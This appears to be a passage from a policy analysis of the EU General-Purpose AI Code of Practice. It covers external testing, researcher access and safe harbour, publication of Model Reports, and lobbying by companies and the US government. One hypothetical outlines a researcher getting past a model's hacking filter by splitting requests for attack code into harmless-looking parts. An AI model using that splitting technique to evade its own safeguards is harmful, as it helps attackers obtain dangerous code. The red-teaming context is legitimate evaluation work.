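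Dropping the 30-day limit on waiting for access matters because companies release new models quickly. A researcher who applies in January and gets access in June may be testing a model that most customers have stopped using. The Chairs gave no specific reason for dropping the limit, which they could have moved into the measure as they did with the time limit on publication. "Adequate" access presumably rules out very long delays, but the AI Office would have to argue this case by case.

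### A researcher who finds a dangerous ability

Suppose a university researcher in the programme gets past the provider's filter by splitting each request for attack code into harmless-looking parts. With the safeguards on, the model then solves 16 of the 40 exercises instead of four. The researcher tells the provider on 1 June 2026 and wants to publish. Under the second draft's target, the provider's policy would have had to allow publication by 31 July. The third draft's limit would have expired on 1 July, and the final text's limit, counted in business days, expires around 13 July.

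On paper, the final text lets researchers publish sooner than the second draft would have, but later than the third. The third draft and the final text also allow a longer delay if publication would increase systemic risk, though the final text reserves this for exceptional cases. Instructions for getting past a hacking filter are an obvious candidate for such a delay, so researchers with the most alarming results may be the least able to rely on the deadline. A delay can be justified while the provider repairs the filter, but neither text sets a maximum length for it.

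The researcher also needs protection from the provider. The third draft's safe harbour barred legal and technical retaliation, so the provider could not sue the researcher or close their account, and the final text keeps this protection. The researcher must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or use the findings as a threat, and must follow the provider's disclosure procedure. The final text adds that evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately use the model to do something that seriously endangers the public. A researcher who tried the attack code on a hospital's network would therefore lose protection.

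These promises bind only the signatory, and they seem to cover only evaluators it accepted into its programme. Someone who discovers the same trick with an ordinary paid account may have no protection under Measure 3.5, although the finding is just as useful. KPI 16.2.6 of the second draft was somewhat broader, since it referred to external assessors acting in good faith under the rules of engagement, but it also let the company write those rules.

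The third draft also barred companies from storing or analysing researchers' inputs and outputs without express permission. The final text keeps that rule for tests before release, but after release it lets signatories store and analyse evaluation results to assess and reduce systemic risk, though not train their models on the test material without permission. The provider might therefore notice the split requests before the researcher reports them and repair the filter earlier, but it can also watch the researcher's work in progress.

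A researcher's findings are now less certain to reach the AI Office. The second draft would have required the provider to include the researcher's report in its Model Report. After stakeholders complained of unnecessary paperwork, the Chairs let providers consolidate such reports in the third draft, which required an update only after a material change in the risks. The final text's rule on attaching external reports covers evaluators who test a model before release, but not researchers who study it afterwards.

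The provider in the example would still have to act. Its case for release rested partly on the claim that the filter cut the score to 10 per cent, and the researcher has raised it to 40. That gives the provider grounds to update its Model Report, which should bring the finding to the AI Office. A smaller rise, such as from 10 to 15 per cent, might never reach the office, because the provider first decides whether a finding undermines its case. Under the second draft's target, both results would have gone into the report.

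Measure 3.5 does not forbid the researcher to contact the AI Office directly on 1 June. The time limit applies to publication, which does not normally include a confidential message to a regulator. But the promise against retaliation mentions testing and publishing, not reporting to the authorities, and a company's disclosure procedure might ask researchers to come to the company first. The third draft also suggested that providers tell outsiders how to report serious incidents directly to the AI Office, but a serious incident must involve actual harm, and in the example nobody has yet used the trick.

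The final text also no longer requires research access in some cases where the earlier drafts did. A signatory does not have to offer free access for a given risk if its model counts as similarly safe to a reference model, the same condition that exempts it from external testing before release. For example, if a provider's new model has the same score as its predecessor on biological weapons, the provider might not have to arrange external testing for that risk before release or give researchers free access to study it afterwards. Researchers could still pay for ordinary access, but they would not get the version without safeguards, and the promise against retaliation might not cover them.

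## What had to be published

Researchers outside a provider's access programme can judge its tests only from what it publishes. The Chairs wrote separate rules for publication and for reporting to the AI Office. Over the four texts, the AI Office lost its right to see reports before release, but it can now insist on complete documents. The public lost more, because in November 2024 the Chairs wanted providers to publish the actual documents, but by July 2025 they required only summaries, and only under a certain condition.

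| Version | What the AI Office received | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | The latest Framework, and each report before the decision it concerned | The Framework and the reports, with redactions |
| Second draft | The unredacted Framework within five business days of an update, and the Model Report by the release date | The Framework and the Model Report "or similar documents", with redactions |
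| Third draft | A Model Report for each model on the market, and clarifications on request | Information relevant to public understanding of the risks, where necessary |
| Final text | The unredacted Framework, and the Model Report with no redactions except those that national security law requires | Summaries of both, if and insofar as necessary, with removals |

### The first draft

Measure 22 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required providers to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports, to help the public, the AI Office and companies that build on the models understand and reduce systemic risks. The Chairs thought this especially important because the science of assessing such risks was so new. The measure set no deadline and was not limited to released models, so as worded it covered even reports that a provider wrote during training.

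A provider could redact information if publishing it would either substantially increase systemic risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

In the hacking example, the provider could have removed the solutions to its 40 exercises and any details that would help someone defeat its filter. It might also have withheld the tools its testers built, if rivals could profit from them. It would have struggled to justify removing the scores of 45 and 10 per cent, the number of exercises or the testers' one-week limit, because those details would be very useful to outside experts but of little help to criminals.

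The Chairs were not sure they had the balance right, and asked at what point public transparency starts to increase systemic risks instead of reducing them. They also asked how burdensome publication would be, given that companies already commonly published model cards and system cards, which describe a new model and some of its test results.

### Commitment 21 of the second draft

According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers said that publishing Model Reports was overly burdensome and went beyond the requirements of the AI Act. The Chairs responded in Commitment 21, which required providers to publish at least the Framework and either the Model Report or a comparable document, such as a model card or system card.

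The Chairs said they had eased the duty in two ways, the first being to allow redaction of sensitive commercial information where the benefit to society was minimal. The first draft already allowed this, and the second repeated the test almost word for word. The test was also looser than the Chairs implied, since a large commercial loss could outweigh a benefit that was more than minimal. The only real addition to the redaction rule was an example, information that would make safeguards less effective if published.

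Letting companies publish a card instead of the report was the more important change. The Chairs reasoned that companies typically published cards with such models anyway, so the extra work would be small. But a company decides what to put in a card. The provider in the example could have published one that gave the 10 per cent score with safeguards and left out the 45 per cent score without them. A redacted report would at least have shown readers where something was missing.

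Three KPIs accompanied the commitment:

- publish a new or updated Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office;
- publish the Model Report, with redactions, within five days of the model's release on the EU market;
- publish a summary of the Model Report, such as a system card, within the same five days.

The second target did not fit the commitment well, because it required the report itself while the commitment allowed a similar document. The Chairs may have meant the third target for providers that chose a card instead, but they did not say so. A provider that followed all three targets literally would have published a redacted report and a summary of it in the same week.

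The publication deadlines were short. A provider had five business days to send an updated Framework to the AI Office, so the public would have seen it at most 20 business days, or four weeks, after the provider confirmed it. If the provider in the example released its model on 1 December 2025, the target date for publishing the Model Report would have been 6 December. Under the final text, a signatory that sends an interim report first can send the full report as late as 22 December, even to the AI Office.

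### Publication "where necessary"

The Chairs removed these deadlines with the other KPIs in March 2025 and changed the publication duty. In Commitment II.16 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories promised to publish information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The commitment no longer named the Framework or the Model Report, and it left how much to publish, including whether a summary was enough, to the more detailed Measure II.16.1.

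The final text makes clear that a summary is enough. In Measure 10.2, Samwald and colleagues require signatories to publish summarised versions of their Framework and Model Reports, and of any updates, "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The text sets no minimum content for the summary of a Framework and no deadline for publishing either summary. Signatories can still publish the full documents, and one that publishes its full Model Report may meet its duty to the AI Office by sending a link to it.

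The word "if" makes the duty conditional, and "insofar as" limits how much a signatory must publish when the condition is met. Under the first draft, a provider needed a reason to withhold a passage, whereas now someone has to show that publication is necessary before any duty applies. Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, and the glossary does not define "necessary", so the signatory will make the first judgement.

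The provider could reach very different conclusions about whether to publish the hacking test results. On a narrow reading, the AI Office has the full report and a consultancy has tested the model, so no public input is needed. On a broad reading, the provider and the consultancy disagree about whether criminals could build tools good enough to raise the score from 45 to 55 per cent. Independent security researchers could help settle that question, so the provider should publish both scores and describe the tools in general terms.

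The text gives some support to the broad reading. Signatories recognise in the recitals that all measures should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and that engaging academics and civil society is important for understanding a model's effects. Measure 10.2 also exempts similarly safe models, and this exemption would be almost pointless if other models rarely required publication. The AI Office could use these arguments against a signatory that published nothing.

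Outsiders would find it harder to argue for publication. To show that publishing the details of the hacking test is necessary, a researcher would have to point to a likely flaw, such as the six exercises whose solutions are on the internet, but can't know about those exercises unless the provider has published the details. So in practice only the AI Office can challenge a decision not to publish.

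Even when the condition is met, the public may learn little. The provider could write that its model's hacking ability is below the level at which the provider requires stricter protection, and that a filter reduces the risk further. That is probably a "high-level description" of the result and the safeguard. Readers would not learn the score, the number of exercises or that the consultancy's score was above the limit. Without the score and the number of exercises, nobody outside could work out that the true success rate might be anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent.

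The rule on removals also became more favourable to companies. Signatories may remove information to keep their safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information, and they no longer have to weigh the commercial harm against the benefit to society. A signatory that can show its testing tools are commercially sensitive can leave them out, however useful they would be to other researchers.

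### Models exempt from publication

A signatory does not have to publish a summary of a Model Report if the model counts as similarly safe to a reference model. It does not have to publish a summary of its Framework if all its models meet this condition.

It is unclear whether the exemption covers a model that is similarly safe for only some risks. The new model in the example has the same score as its predecessor on biological weapons but a higher one on hacking. Elsewhere in the final text, Samwald and colleagues list similar safety as one ground for skipping a six-monthly update, and they require it "for each identified systemic risk". Measure 10.2 lacks those words. The sensible reading is that the higher hacking score means the publication rule still covers the whole model, but the provider might argue that its summary can leave out biological weapons.

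The exemption can also leave a gap in the public record. A reference model may date from before July 2025, when the Code did not yet require signatories to publish anything. If the company published little about that model, it can now publish nothing about a similar successor.

### Does the AI Act require publication?

Providers told the Chairs that the duty to publish went beyond the Act. Two industry papers in the German parliament's lobby register made a similar argument about the Code in general. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* asked the Chairs to keep closer to the Act's scope and avoid "significant expansions" of the legal text. After the Chairs had made publication conditional, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* said some provisions still went beyond the Act's requirements.

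This argument is a strong reading of the Act. Article 53 requires providers to give their evaluation results to the AI Office on request, and Article 78 protects the confidentiality of what the office receives. The legislators required publication where they wanted it. Article 53 also requires providers to publish a summary of a model's training data, as the European Commission pointed out when the third draft appeared, but the Act has no similar rule for evaluations.

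The final text cites Article 53(1)(a) and Article 55(1) as the legal basis for its publication duty. Article 53(1)(a) concerns documentation for the authorities. Article 55(1) requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so it can support a duty to publish only where publication serves that purpose. This probably explains the Chairs' choice of condition, although the final text gives no reason for it. The condition lets them say that they are asking for nothing beyond the Act, but it also makes the duty easier to avoid.

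The argument for publication is mainly scientific. Outside researchers cannot check an evaluation they cannot see, and in a young field many evaluations will have mistakes that the evaluators miss. A researcher who knows the hacking exercises might recognise that six of them have published solutions, while an official at the AI Office might not. Publication would also let researchers compare companies' methods and improve on them. The second draft named "external researchers" among those the duty was meant to help, but neither the third draft's commitment nor Measure 10.2 mentions them.

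The final text requires tests to be reproducible, but this does not help outside researchers who want to check the results much, because a signatory can show that it complies by giving its data and code to the AI Office alone. The AI Office can then repeat the hacking test or ask an expert to do so.

Some civil society groups thought the third draft allowed too much secrecy. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) complained that providers had to disclose only "contact details". This complaint was apparently about the Code's transparency section, which covers documentation for all general-purpose models, rather than Commitment II.16. Under the final version of that section, signatories still show their documentation on request to the AI Office and to companies that use the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

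If the provider published its exercises, later models could train on them and the test would lose its value. If it published the exact way to get past its filter, criminals could use it. These dangers justify removing particular details, as the first draft allowed, but not withholding the score, the number of exercises or the time spent on testing. The objection about burden is also weaker for a summary than for a full report, since the provider has already written the report and only has to shorten it.

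### What signatories have published

It is unclear whether any signatory has published a summary of its Framework or a Model Report that cites the Code. The nearest example is OpenAI's outline of how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the Code, as reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). The article appeared on 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. This general account helps readers understand the company's approach, but it does not summarise the risks and test results of one model.

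Signatories do not have to mention the Code in their summaries, so a lack of references to it does not prove that they are ignoring the duty. An ordinary system card could meet Measure 10.2 if it describes the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. The measure also sets no deadline, so if a signatory publishes nothing about a new model, outsiders cannot tell whether it is late, considers publication unnecessary, is relying on the exemption for similarly safe models or has broken its promise. The second draft's targets would have let outsiders check whether a summary was late.

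Measure 10.2 also does not apply to every large developer. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, reports that Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has not promised to publish summaries. The analysis also reports that a company it calls "Xia", apparently xAI, signed only the safety chapter. Measure 10.2 is in that chapter, so it still binds the company.

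The AI Office may be able to find out why the provider in the example published nothing, although the public could not. The glossary of the final text includes the measures in Commitment 10, one of which is publication, among the ways of reducing systemic risk. A decision that publication was unnecessary is therefore arguably one of the key decisions that a signatory must record.

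## What AI companies and the US government asked for

AI companies lobbied against many of the Code's rules on testing, reporting and publication, but they lobbied harder on the copyright chapter. A representative of an AI governance non-profit said the industry had pushed back on external evaluation, but "it is nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The remark appears in *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU.

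Most of what the companies sent to the AI Office is not public. Some of their other papers are, because lobbyists in Germany must file in a public register the papers they send to ministries and members of parliament. So more is known about what Google, and probably Microsoft, asked for than about the requests of OpenAI, Anthropic or the French company Mistral.

### Early objections

The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, objected to "extensive publication mandates" and to testing by the AI Office and "undefined third parties". It was probably commenting on the first draft, which named the AI Office as a possible tester and did not define an appropriate evaluator. Heiber, writing for the Chamber, also warned that the AI Office would hold highly sensitive data without robust security, and that publication could reveal trade secrets to competitors, including Chinese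 ones.

The warning about security deserves more attention than it got. In the hacking example, a thief who stole a Model Report would learn how well the model attacks computer systems without its safeguards and which tools work best with it. This is a reason for the AI Office to protect the reports properly, but only a weak reason to send it less information.

### The joint paper on the second draft

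After the second draft, several providers agreed on a confidential response, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. It does not name them, but Google's German subsidiary sent it to the German government in February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025). The providers welcomed some clarifications but asked for large changes to the testing rules.

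| Second draft | What the companies wanted |
|---|---|
| External assessment before release if the model might add risk or the provider lacked expertise | Optional, and encouraged only if both conditions were met and the added risk was, for example, "substantial" |
| More grey-box and white-box access for testers, and "non-restrictive" access after release | Access through an API only |
| Testers can report their results independently | Testers cannot disclose results publicly |
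| Provider states any disagreement with its testers in the Model Report | No such duty |
| Provider justifies its choice of testers in the Model Report | Justification only if the AI Office asks |
| Evaluations repeated every six months | Evaluations repeated after material changes |

They called deeper access for testers a "red line", and their argument for this was the strongest in the paper. The second draft told providers to guard their models' weights closely but also to work towards letting more outsiders inspect them, and stolen weights can't be recalled. But a provider can reduce the risk of theft by having testers work on its own premises and computers, and the second draft already let providers take the risk of leaks into account.

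The companies wanted to stop testers from publishing because publication "could disincentivize necessary cooperation". That is true if testing is voluntary, since a company is less likely to invite a tester who may embarrass it. The argument is much weaker if testing is mandatory, because the company cannot simply decline to cooperate. It therefore depended on their other request, that external assessment be optional.

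They gave no reason for dropping the duty to state disagreements. They complained about paperwork in general, but in the hacking example the provider would have needed to add only a sentence or two to meet this duty.

Complaints about burden were more justified for the six-monthly reruns. The companies argued that a fixed schedule would divert safety staff from more useful work, and a model that has not changed will often give the same results. They overlooked changes outside the model, such as better hacking tools, unless "material changes" was meant to include these.

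In the paper's section on transparency, the companies went further, arguing that test results were likely to contain trade secrets and that providers could produce "a general statement explaining any testing carried out" instead of describing all tests and results. This would have fallen short of the AI Act, which requires documentation of the testing process and the evaluation results, although the companies asked the Chairs elsewhere in the paper to keep to the text of the Act.

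### Google and Microsoft

Google also sent the German finance ministry a two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* on 17 February 2025. It argued that mandatory third-party risk assessments contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, could expose intellectual property and would create bottlenecks.

The bottleneck argument is serious. If a handful of qualified teams have to test every leading model before its release, companies will have to queue, which can delay a product by months even if no tester finds anything wrong. But Google called the duty mandatory without mentioning the second draft's conditions and its exception for failed searches, which already made the duty depend partly on risk.

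The summary also includes a puzzling sentence right after the objection to third-party assessment: "Independent testing should be preferred". Google may have meant testing by independent teams inside the company, or by outsiders it chose voluntarily.

Google complained that reports "every 6 months" would keep essential staff from their work and that the KPIs would create perverse incentives. The Chairs gave a similar reason when they dropped the KPIs a month later.

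Two other papers in the German register apparently came from Microsoft. Both appear in the same entry in Lobbyregister (2025), so one company probably filed them. The earlier one, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, makes a good argument against the KPI on engineering hours. A company that automates part of its adversarial testing might do in ten hours what used to take a hundred, so its tests could improve while its KPI score fell. The paper therefore argues that the Chairs should set outcomes and let providers choose their methods.

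The same paper was less absolute about access than the joint one. It objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, and time, computing power and engineering support on request, because companies had so far given such access only to selected testers under strict conditions. It proposed that the Code recognise external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties instead. These can find many faults cheaply because large numbers of people look for them. But most bounty hunters work with the released model, so they can learn whether its filter can be bypassed, though not necessarily what the model can do without it. A bug bounty for the released product would not have checked the 45 per cent score in the hacking example.

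The companies also claimed repeatedly that the Code revived ideas that legislators had rejected. Boniface de Champris of CCIA, a trade association whose members include large technology companies, told Haeck (2025), in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, that debates beyond the Act's scope had taken up months, including one on a proposal "explicitly rejected by EU legislators". He did not identify the proposal in the quoted remark. The claim has some basis if he meant external testing. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for model evaluation involving independent experts, which the articles of the final Act do not require, although a voluntary code can ask for more than the law does.

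### Meta, and the industry's more favourable statements

Meta rejected the Code more bluntly than the other large companies. In a confidential paper quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, it called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" at an event in Brussels in February 2025 and said the company would not sign it in its current form (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*). The same month, an executive at Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Politico that the rules on copyright and third-party testing went too far.

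Meta's quoted remarks suggest that it opposed the Code as a whole, and none of them concerns external testing or the Model Report. Google and Microsoft, by contrast, named the measures they wanted changed.

Companies sometimes spoke more favorably of the Code. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, acknowledged in Paris in February that the Code largely matched industry best practice. This is a second-hand account in an opinion piece, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting and wants strong rules. If the account is accurate, the disagreement was more about turning common practices into duties than about the practices themselves. A company can use outside testers for one model and skip them for the next if only its own policy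 requires them.

### Requests after the third draft

Industry groups acknowledged that the third draft had dropped the KPIs and shortened the list of commitments. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* describes an open letter in which twelve European digital associations called the draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction". They still found the reporting duties too cumbersome. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) complained of "highly demanding and costly reporting and compliance burdens" in *Risks to Europe’s Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 31 March 2025. It was particularly concerned about industrial users of AI, though most of them would not have had to write a Model Report.

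The same company, apparently Microsoft, filed a second paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. Its main request, that external assessment be voluntary, closely matched the one in the joint paper on the second draft. It suggested that outside experts cooperate more loosely, for example by contributing to tests that the company itself runs.

It also objected to Measure II.9.2, which required providers to send the AI Office a forecast of the model's abilities, its possible risks and their testing plans four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, usually before training had finished. The company argued that such a report would be "premature, incomplete, and misleading", and that the Model Report would later cover the same topics with better evidence.

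This is reasonable if the purpose is to judge the finished model. But the Model Report arrives after the tests are over, while an early report lets the AI Office object to a plan that the provider can still change. If the provider in the hacking example had told the office in the summer that its testers would have only one week, the office could have asked for more time before the December release.

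Another request was to limit multilingual evaluations to the languages a provider claims to support, because tests in other languages are scarce. This would reduce costs, but users can still write to a model in unlisted languages, and some might do so to get past a filter.

Microsoft's public comments were milder than these papers. Its president, Brad Smith, said in the spring that the Code "can be helpful", but less so if too many things in it competed with each other.

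### The US Mission's letter

In April 2025, after the third draft, the US government also objected to the Code. Its Mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission and several European governments. In *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, published by the news service MLex on 25 April, Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported that the Mission argued against adopting the Code in its current form. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the letter had arrived.

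The letter is not public, and the press accounts differ in how far they think it went:

- Bertuzzi (2025), in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU’s code of practice*, drew on a detailed commentary that MLex had seen. The administration asked the Commission to pause the implementation of the AI Act, or at least to correct the Code's flaws.
- An unnamed source told Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) that the Mission wanted the Act put on hold unless the Commission dealt with its concerns.
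- A publishers' association wrote in STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the Mission had acknowledged improvements in the draft and urged further changes.
- Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* described the Mission as insisting on the Code's withdrawal.

The first account is probably the most reliable because it is based on the commentary itself. It is also compatible with the second and third, since the Mission could have praised some changes while asking for a pause. The claim that the Mission wanted the Code withdrawn seems exaggerated, because it would then have had no need to explain how to amend it.

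Bertuzzi lists five amendments that the Mission wanted: more flexibility, less prescription, closer alignment with the Act, stronger protection of trade secrets and a clearer relationship with EU copyright law. None mentions external testing or evaluation reports. The requests for less prescription and stronger protection of trade secrets could apply to the third draft's long list of what testers should receive, or equally to the documentation that all providers have to keep. The letter is therefore weak evidence that the US government objected to external testing in particular. A pause in the Act would have affected testing more than any amendment to the Code, because it could have suspended the legal duty to evaluate models.

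The letter did resemble the companies' complaints. Haeck's Politico report on it quotes the sentence "Several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act", which could have come from almost any of the industry papers. Kaplan had said in February that the US administration was prepared to defend American technology companies, and that "we're going to make sure that they understand what we experience". His remark shows that Meta intended to brief the administration, but it doesn't show that Meta or any other company helped to write the letter.

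Two other statements by the administration were broader still and were not about evaluations. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance attacked the tightening of AI regulation (Fortune, 2025). President Trump described EU technology rules as "a form of taxation".

The US government may have affected the political mood in Brussels more than the companies' behaviour. An AI Office official said in May that American companies did not seem to have changed their attitude to the Code since the change of administration (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The official had an interest in describing the process as healthy, but most of the large American companies did eventually sign.

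### Did the companies have privileged access?

On 30 April 2025, two days before the legal deadline for the Code, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published a joint investigation. Both are campaign groups that want less corporate lobbying. They interviewed insiders, several of whom insisted on anonymity, and analysed lobbying documents, including confidential papers by Google and Microsoft that had gone to EU member states.

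Their main claim was that model providers "enjoyed structural advantages". Providers attended dedicated workshops with the Chairs, and the invitation list included fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to the groups' sources, did not receive the minutes they had been promised.

The others took part in working group meetings and plenaries, where they submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During meetings, participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. A participant from the rights group Article 19 said officials told them then that only minor changes were still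 possible.

The Commission rejected the charge. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Regnier said nobody had received "structural favouring" and all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops, which the Chairs had openly acknowledged.

In reply, CCIA pointed out that providers made up only 5 per cent of the roughly 1,000 interested parties. Google had complained to the Commission in January that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. This imbalance matters little because the Chairs were weighing arguments rather than counting votes. A company that can explain to the Chairs in a small meeting why a test is impractical has a better chance of persuading them than an organisation whose question must first prove more popular than others.

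There was good reason to meet the companies separately, since they know what testing a model involves and would have to carry out the rules. Even some critics accepted this. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. Caroli and Uuk called the approach understandable but regretted that civil society did not get the same treatment. The stronger complaint is that other participants did not see the minutes, so they could not respond to the arguments made in those meetings.

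The investigation provides less evidence about evaluation reporting than about other parts of the Code. Its main examples of successful lobbying are the removal of large-scale discrimination from the list of mandatory risks and the softening of the copyright rules. It quotes the complaint about external evaluation only in passing. The investigation was also published before the final text, so it could not cover the changes made in May and June.

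The investigators also noticed that Google and Microsoft had asked for the change on discrimination in identical words, and concluded that the two had coordinated. The joint paper on the second draft makes this very likely, since its signatories described it as "shared feedback". The paper apparently written by Microsoft also repeats, word for word, the joint paper's complaint about "overly detailed technical documentation expectations". The Chairs may therefore have received the same position several times from companies that appeared to be acting separately. Coordination is normal in lobbying, but it makes the number of companies requesting a change a poor guide to how many reached that view independently.

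In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a stronger claim about access in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text, but they gave no source. Nemitz is a former Commission director and Oueslati had campaigned for mandatory external assessment, so both were close to the process but not neutral. If the claim is correct, the companies could comment on exact wording in the last weeks, while civil society groups had to guess what the text contained.

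Meta reportedly announced in February, months before the Code was final, that it would not sign. Kaplan's reported statement was narrower, because he was talking about the Code "in its present form".

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

The two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. According to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), the complaint, planned for 4 June 2025, concerned the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting, and did not cover the workshops.

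The groups claimed that two of the contractors, Wavestone and Intellera, had a commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The third contractor, the Centre for European Policy Studies, is a think tank whose corporate members included Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The Commission's tender had ruled out conflicting interests that might harm the work.

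How much this mattered depends on what the contractors did. The groups' sources said the contractors managed stakeholders, collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising is the sensitive task, because a consultant who condensed 30 pages on external testing into one paragraph might have passed on only the points they thought important. Nobody has shown that any summary was slanted. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be problematic from a democratic point of view.

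It is unclear how the complaint ended. The Ombudsman opened a separate inquiry on 19 February 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026), it responded to a complaint by a member of the European Parliament about the Code's rules on energy data.

### The letters of June and July 2025

In the last weeks before publication, European companies asked for more time. In a letter on 30 June, 33 founders and investors called the Code "incomplete" and warned that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist in workable form. On 3 July, 46 chief executives of leading European companies asked the EU to pause the rules on high-risk AI systems and on general-purpose models for two years.

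The founders' concern about timing was fair. The Code was late, so providers that wanted to rely on it would have only a few weeks to study it before the Act's duties began, and setting up an external test alone could take eight weeks. But the AI Act had been public since 2024, and few of the signatories are likely to have built models large enough for the safety chapter to cover.

The chief executives wanted a two-year pause, which would have postponed the duties in the Act itself, including the duty to evaluate models with systemic risk. The reported passages from both letters contain no criticism of external testing or the Model Report.

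Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, signed the second letter. Three months earlier, according to Caroli and Uuk, he had said publicly that regulation was not Europe's problem. Mistral may have changed its mind, or it may have thought a delay was worth requesting even if the rules were tolerable. The Commission refused to "stop the clock", and the law firm King & Spalding considered that refusal more important than the Code itself.

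### Who signed and who refused

The final text appeared on 10 July. Trade associations thought the safety chapter had improved but still disliked the Code. *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews) reports that CCIA acknowledged the safety and security measures were more streamlined but called the Code as a whole still too prescriptive. The Business Software Alliance called the text more flexible and "therefore workable" (BSA, 2025).

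Bitkom, the German digital industry association, praised the chapter for focusing on results and no longer prescribing particular methods, but complained of "very comprehensive but vaguely formulated testing obligations". The praise appears in Bitkom's German press release and the complaint in an English version from Silicon Saxony. Both wishes are difficult to satisfy together, because if the Code does not prescribe how a provider must test for hacking ability, the provider has more freedom but cannot be certain in advance that the AI Office will accept its test.

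The day after publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI were still undecided, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. They later made different decisions.

| Company | Decision | Reasons or reservations it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced within days that it would sign | A workable way to meet the EU rules |
| Microsoft | Likely to sign on 18 July, then signed | None specific to testing |
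| Meta | Refused on 18 July | Legal uncertainty, and measures far beyond the Act |
| Google | Announced on 30 July that it would sign | Concerns about copyright, trade secrets and approval delays |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | None specific to testing |

Amazon signed as well, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. The Commission's public list of signatories also includes Anthropic and Mistral. Mistral signed within weeks of asking for a two-year pause.

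Announcing Meta's refusal to sign, Kaplan said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He said the Code would create legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also argued that it could slow AI progress in Europe and harm European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. He did not specify which measures he thought went beyond the Act, so it is impossible to tell whether the rules on external testing influenced the decision.

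The argument about uncertainty is odd in that the Act's duties still bind Meta, which now has to justify its own testing methods without a document that sets out what is expected. Meta avoids specific promises, such as five random samples from each evaluation or a search for external evaluators, but does not gain more certainty.

*Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) summarises Google's reservations, which partly repeat its February complaints. Its concern about "approval delays" could refer to the time that external tests take before a release, although the Code gives the AI Office no power to approve or refuse one. Google signed even though it had called deeper access for outside testers a red line five months earlier. The final text let Google decide how much access its testers needed, within limits that the AI Office can question.

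xAI's choice is the most surprising, given how hard companies had fought over external testing. It accepted the chapter that requires outside evaluators and reports to the regulator, and declined the ones on copyright and transparency. For at least one developer, then, the safety chapter was the easiest part of the Code to accept.

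## What civil society, researchers and members of parliament asked for

Civil society groups, academics and members of the European Parliament also lobbied the Commission throughout the drafting. Many wanted outsiders to test models, but this was rarely their main subject. In spring 2025 they wrote mostly about which risks providers had to assess, and in early July about publication. Both issues affected what the AI Office and the public would learn from a provider's tests.

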